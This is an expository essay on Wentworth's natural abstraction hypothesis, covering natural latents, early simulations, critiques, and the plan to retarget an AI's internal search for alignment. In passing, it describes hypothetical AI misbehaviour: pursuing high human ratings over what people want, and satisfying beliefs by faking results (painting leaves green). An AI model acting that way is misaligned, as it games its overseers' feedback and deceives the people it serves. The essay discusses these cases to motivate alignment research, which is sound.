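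Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates, so a system that can pass along only a little information will tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that cannot rely on any single input will tend to track it.

An exact natural latent also satisfies the 2020 condition, with X_1 as the low-level system and X_2 as everything far away. Redundancy makes the latent a function of X_1, and mediation means that X_1 provides no further information about X_2 once the latent is known. The latent is the smallest such summary, because every other valid summary also mediates between X_1 and X_2 and therefore determines the latent.

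The reverse does not hold, as the earlier two-bit example shows. There, Y is a noisy copy of the bit a, and the smallest summary of X is a. This summary mediates between X and Y, but it is not redundant, because Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. An empty latent is perfectly redundant, but X and Y still share 0.531 bits given it, so it does not mediate. An exact natural latent would have to be determined by X and Y each on their own and account for everything they share, and no quantity in this example does both.

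Repetition can make up for the noise. If two regions each held eleven copies of a, with each copy independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote in either region would leave less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty about a. The bit would then be very nearly a natural latent over the two regions.

### What the experiments found

Wentworth first tested abstractability in a simulated world. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), he built a network of 50,000 variables, each a weighted sum of a few others plus random noise. Most pairs of variables were far apart, as in physical space. He picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and found that a summary of at most seven numbers, and probably three, contained all the information one carried about the other.

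He then compared the first neighbourhood with a third and got a similar result. Two of the three numbers that summarised the first neighbourhood were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging the neighbourhood added variables at its boundary but did not lengthen the summary. In networks where every variable is only a few steps from every other, summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and matched less reliably.

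This is what abstractability predicts, but only for a world of linear relationships. In a September 2021 update, also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth reported that he could not extend the method to chaotic systems. A linear approximation describes a small region of a system's possible states, and the information that chaos destroys depends on behaviour outside that region. He had planned to simulate realistic systems and check whether people would recognise the summaries relevant at a distance, but the simulations needed much faster algorithms. He returned to theoretical work, which led to the Telephone Theorem.

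In 2022, Wentworth ran some quick checks on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In a network that classified the digits, a handful of misclassified or borderline images dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for hardly mattered. Networks that generated digits gave better results. He took two that had been trained separately, found inputs that made them generate nearly the same image, and examined how small changes to the inputs could alter it. The possible alterations were roughly the same in both networks. Separate regions of an image also depended mainly on the same few directions of change, as the hypothesis would suggest. He called this rough testing and said he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory.

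Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that there had been no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. He replied that he ran experiments to find out what was true rather than to produce an impressive proof for others, and that the details he had yet to work out were the hardest to measure. Soon afterwards, he and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network. The editor did not work very well, and they came to see the effort as a major mistake because it taught them so little.

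In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that a couple of simple visual features appeared in several designs of vision network, including some trained on a different set of photographs. They described their evidence as anecdotal. Huh and colleagues (2024), whom Wentworth and Lorell cite, argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

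Some evidence also counts against strong convergence. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

These comparisons provide evidence about whether networks learn the same features, but little evidence about whether those features summarise the information that is relevant at a distance. An edge detector, for example, responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring pixels. It is close to the most efficient way of encoding such patterns, so networks could all learn it even if Wentworth were wrong about distance.

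Shared training data could also produce agreement between networks. A critic of the convergence claims argued in February 2026 that networks learn from text that people chose to write and photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for the wavelengths human eyes can see. The critic accepted the mathematics of natural latents but expected networks to converge on the human-scale world as people record it.

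Disagreement between networks isn't decisive either, because combining group elements involves no notion of distance, and the translation theorem allows two minds to encode the same natural latent in completely different ways. A more direct test would be to train networks with different senses and goals in a simulated world where the experimenter already knew which summaries were relevant at a distance, and then look for those summaries inside the networks. Wentworth's 2021 plan included a simpler version of this test, training a predictor or agent in a world with known abstractions.

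## What it offers interpretability and alignment

Wentworth wants machines and people to share concepts because people's values are about the things those concepts describe. In the AXRP interview, he said that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. If values could concern any arrangement of particles, an engineer who wants an AI to respect someone's values would have far too many possibilities to search. A theory that picked out the high-level things in a low-level model would rule out most of those possibilities.

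Wentworth illustrates how many labelled examples this could save with a baby learning the word "apple". There are 2^100 possible black-and-white pictures ten pixels wide and ten high, and a rule for spotting apples could classify each one as an apple or not. Finding the right rule by elimination would take about 10^30 labelled pictures, but babies need only one or two apples. Wentworth infers that they already expect words to refer to certain kinds of things, and natural abstractions would explain which kinds. The example shows that babies start with strong expectations, but evolution could have given them expectations that have little to do with information at a distance.

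*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), in which Wentworth explains his research strategy, adds a difficulty that he calls the Pointers Problem. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. An AI that aimed only at the person's beliefs could paint the brown leaves green. But "the tree" is a variable in that person's model of the world, and nobody has a general way to get from such a variable to the actual tree.

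### Picking out one flower

Wentworth had already tried the definition on a single object in *Pointing to a Flower* (May 2020). He imagined simulating a garden molecule by molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then track that flower.

A program can't track a flower by following its original molecules, because the flower replaces most of them, or by watching its original region, because the flower may move. Searching for the same shape fails when the flower blooms or when a similar one grows beside it.

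Wentworth proposes drawing an object's boundary through time as well as space, and choosing it so that any slight change would make the summary of far-relevant information larger. Suppose a flower's colour takes 1 bit to describe and the arrangement of its cells takes 1,000 bits, and neither changes between Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday the gardener moves the pot to the other end of the garden. If the boundary follows the flower, things far away depend only on its colour, so the summary needs 1 bit. If the boundary stays put, it contains the flower on Monday and empty air on Tuesday. Tuesday's flower is now far away, and predicting it requires both the colour and the cell arrangement of Monday's flower, so the summary needs 1,001 bits.

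A single petal and the whole flower each have a locally smallest summary, so the user's first boundary has to settle which one the program should follow. The north half of a flower has no such summary, and Wentworth noted that no culture seems to have a word for it.

He also listed some problems. Microwaves might carry details of the flower's insides a long way. He proposed counting the microwaves as nearby, but this again leaves the choice of neighbourhood awkwardly open. A boundary that moved around to follow individual particles might need an even smaller summary, so he added a penalty for complicated boundaries. He had no working simulation, and suggested testing the idea on a wave, which moves and changes shape while its particles are replaced but takes much less computation to simulate.

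A reader pointed out that words such as "emotion", "grammar" and "running" don't refer to objects with a lasting internal structure, and Wentworth agreed. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because "friendship" and "fairness" don't refer to such objects either. Wentworth also told AXRP that his framework did not handle mathematical concepts such as a group in algebra. He counted agency as a mathematical concept, and alignment researchers particularly want to define it.

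### The plan

Wentworth's plan for aligning an AI has three steps:

1. Understand abstraction and agency well enough for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, to give results that still hold in new situations.
2. Look through the AI's internal concepts for a good target.
3. Redirect the AI's internal search process toward that target.

Wentworth calls the last step "Retarget the Search", and set it out in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). If an AI contains a general process that searches for ways to achieve whatever goal it is given, much as a navigation app finds routes to any destination, engineers could find where the AI stores its goal and replace it. This would avoid what alignment researchers call the inner alignment problem, which is that training may not give an AI the goal its developers intended. Engineers would still have to choose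 the right goal, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Wentworth uses "alignment by default" to mean that networks learn human concepts anyway and rewarding good behaviour is enough to align them. He gave this roughly a 10% chance of working. He expects networks to learn the concepts but has doubts about the rewards, and *The Plan − 2023 Version* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on why. The people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those mistakes. An AI could therefore have an accurate concept of what people want but pursue high ratings instead. So the plan needs a way to set the goal directly, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

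### What to look for inside a network

A network stores what it has learned in many numbers, and a researcher has to decide which of them to read together as one concept. Individual artificial neurons are an obvious choice, but many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that researchers have picked a convenient unit instead of discovering the one the network uses. He makes the same criticism of reading concepts from directions in a network's activity.

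Suppose half the pictures a network sees contain a tree. One neuron holds a random bit, and another is 1 when that bit differs from the correct answer to "is there a tree?" (1 for yes, 0 for no) and 0 otherwise. Neither neuron alone carries any information about whether there is a tree, but the two together determine the answer. A researcher who checked neurons one at a time would conclude that the network contained no information about trees.

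Jenner gave what he called his best story of how a theory of abstraction would help. A researcher would first find a part of the network that holds a natural abstraction, then look at training examples that activate it. Since there are relatively few natural abstractions, a few examples should be enough to identify it. If the researcher started from an arbitrary neuron instead, it might respond to trees in the first ten pictures and to something quite different in the eleventh.

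An imperfect translation can be good enough. Suppose an AI scores plans out of 100 using its version of a human concept, and its scores are always within 1 point of what people would give. The plan it ranks highest can then be at most 2 points worse than the best one, since the AI can overrate the first by 1 point and underrate the second by 1. A concept that is accurate on ordinary plans but badly wrong on unusual ones is dangerous, because an AI searching for high scores will tend to find the plans it overrates. This is why the alignment plan calls for interpretability that generalises.

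Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted that interpretability needs Wentworth's theory. They argued that researchers already understand a network's inputs, and can test guesses about what its internal values mean by working out how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth replied that this has worked mainly for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors. Researchers can already inspect every connection in a network's circuit, so if the inputs and the circuit were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. Jenner agreed that the successes had been on small circuits. Wentworth seems right that the inputs and the circuit aren't enough, but researchers might need better tools for handling large circuits instead of a theory of abstraction.

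The theory also lacks an account of how networks encode information, which interpretability needs. Wentworth's equations measure information, and the pair of neurons in the tree example carries as much information about trees as a single "tree" neuron would. The definition can therefore specify what information a network should hold about a distant tree, but not where or in what form. Wentworth conceded this in 2023 and still listed encoding as unsolved in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025).

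### Testing an explanation by intervention

Another group of methods, based on causal abstraction, starts with a researcher's guess about how a network works. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activity in the part that supposedly holds the first sum from the second run into the first. If the guess is right, the answer should change from 6 to 12, because the network is now adding 9 and 3. If many such swaps give the predicted answers, that is good evidence for the guess.

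These methods test what a network does with a value, whereas mutual information can't distinguish a value the network uses from one it doesn't use. But the researcher has to supply the explanation being tested. Wentworth hopes that a theory of abstraction would indicate which explanations are worth testing.

The methods, too, still need an assumption about how networks encode concepts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the researcher may use an arbitrarily complicated translation between them. They even got perfect scores from language models with random, untrained weights on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only simple, linear translations, but that assumes networks store concepts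 linearly.

### Where the work stood at the end of 2025

Wentworth divides the remaining work into a "territory-first" line, which studies physical systems, and a "mind-first" line, which studies trained networks. He hopes the two will eventually lead to what *The Plan − 2023 Version* calls a "grand theorem", showing that certain structures inside a trained system tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers could then train a network on some environment and use the network's internal structures to identify the things in that environment that many kinds of mind would recognise.

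The territory-first line of work has produced the Telephone Theorem and natural latents, which Wentworth considers arguably the only rigorous foothold so far. According to the 2025 update, it still lacks a theory of how to represent the summaries and what laws relate them. For a gas, the mathematics might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the relevant variables, but it would not supply the equation connecting them. Nor does anyone know how to generate a realistic sample of the small-scale detail from a summary.

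Wentworth also asks why so many technical descriptions, from electronic circuits to software, are boxes joined by lines. One reader suggested that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws such a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need too many arrows to read. If that is the reason, the diagrams are better evidence about human minds than about the world.

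The mind-first line of work is less advanced. The plan is to train networks of different designs on images or video of the physical world and look for what they all represent. Wentworth wants to find general laws for how a network comes to represent patterns in its data, so that researchers could use the network to discover patterns they didn't know about. He thinks the work will probably need *singular learning theory*, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of the parameter settings that fit its data.

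A reader objected that the basic version of that theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting, whereas real training moves in small steps. By the reader's rough estimate, the time needed to find a solution grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be learned at once. A network may be unable to learn a 1,000-part solution all at once but able to learn it 50 parts at a time. Which concepts a network acquires could then depend on whether it can learn them gradually, as well as on how useful they are.

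Few people are working on these questions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Some readers of the update thought the task was much larger than Wentworth supposed. One compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on a great many separate ideas.

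### Finding a target

In the same discussion, a reader raised a problem for the plan's second step, arguing that concepts such as "love" and "humor" may come naturally to people because of how human minds work, and less naturally to an AI built differently. Love doesn't determine which signals reach a distant observer the way a gear's speed does. An AI surrounded by people would still have good reason to learn the concept, since it helps predict what they do. But predicting where people will apply the word today is easier than knowing how they would extend it to new situations. The reader expected that extension to depend on the human mind as well, along with the way people would revise their values after long reflection.

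Another reader replied that a mind built like ours would be more likely to contain the concept of human values, but that engineers would find it no easier to locate that concept there.

Wentworth had partly anticipated the difficulty. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he guessed that an AI's internal language would express "user intention" more easily than "human values", and he wanted experiments on which targets were easy to express. An AI that follows its user's intentions would not need a complete account of what people value, but it would be only as safe as its user.

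### Whether there is a search to redirect

The last step assumes that advanced AI systems will contain a search process that works for any goal. A reader of the 2022 post thought this unlikely, because general search is slow compared with shortcuts suited to a particular task. Another cited Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, but its rules for judging positions are designed for winning, so they would be useless if someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible.

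Wentworth answered that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a helpful guide wherever the exit is. He also described a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. People can evidently plan for almost any goal. The first reader came to accept that an AI might work this way, but still expected real systems to rely more on what they had learned for their training tasks.

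A commenter on the 2025 update suspected that an AI's values would be spread messily through its mind, as a person's are, with no single place to write a new goal. Someone else replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and plan well for them, so the ability to plan must be fairly separate from the goals.

The commenter agreed about short periods but not long ones. Making somebody work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes seemed feasible, at least with a century or more of progress in neuroscience and philosophy. Editing a person stranded on a desert island to spend much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory seemed much harder. The person would keep asking "why am I doing this?", and asking such questions is part of what makes someone good at mathematics. This is a problem for Wentworth's plan because a redirected AI would have to keep its new target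 while it learned and changed. Wentworth allowed that the assumption might fail, and suggested that an AI without a redirectable search might be less dangerous to begin with.
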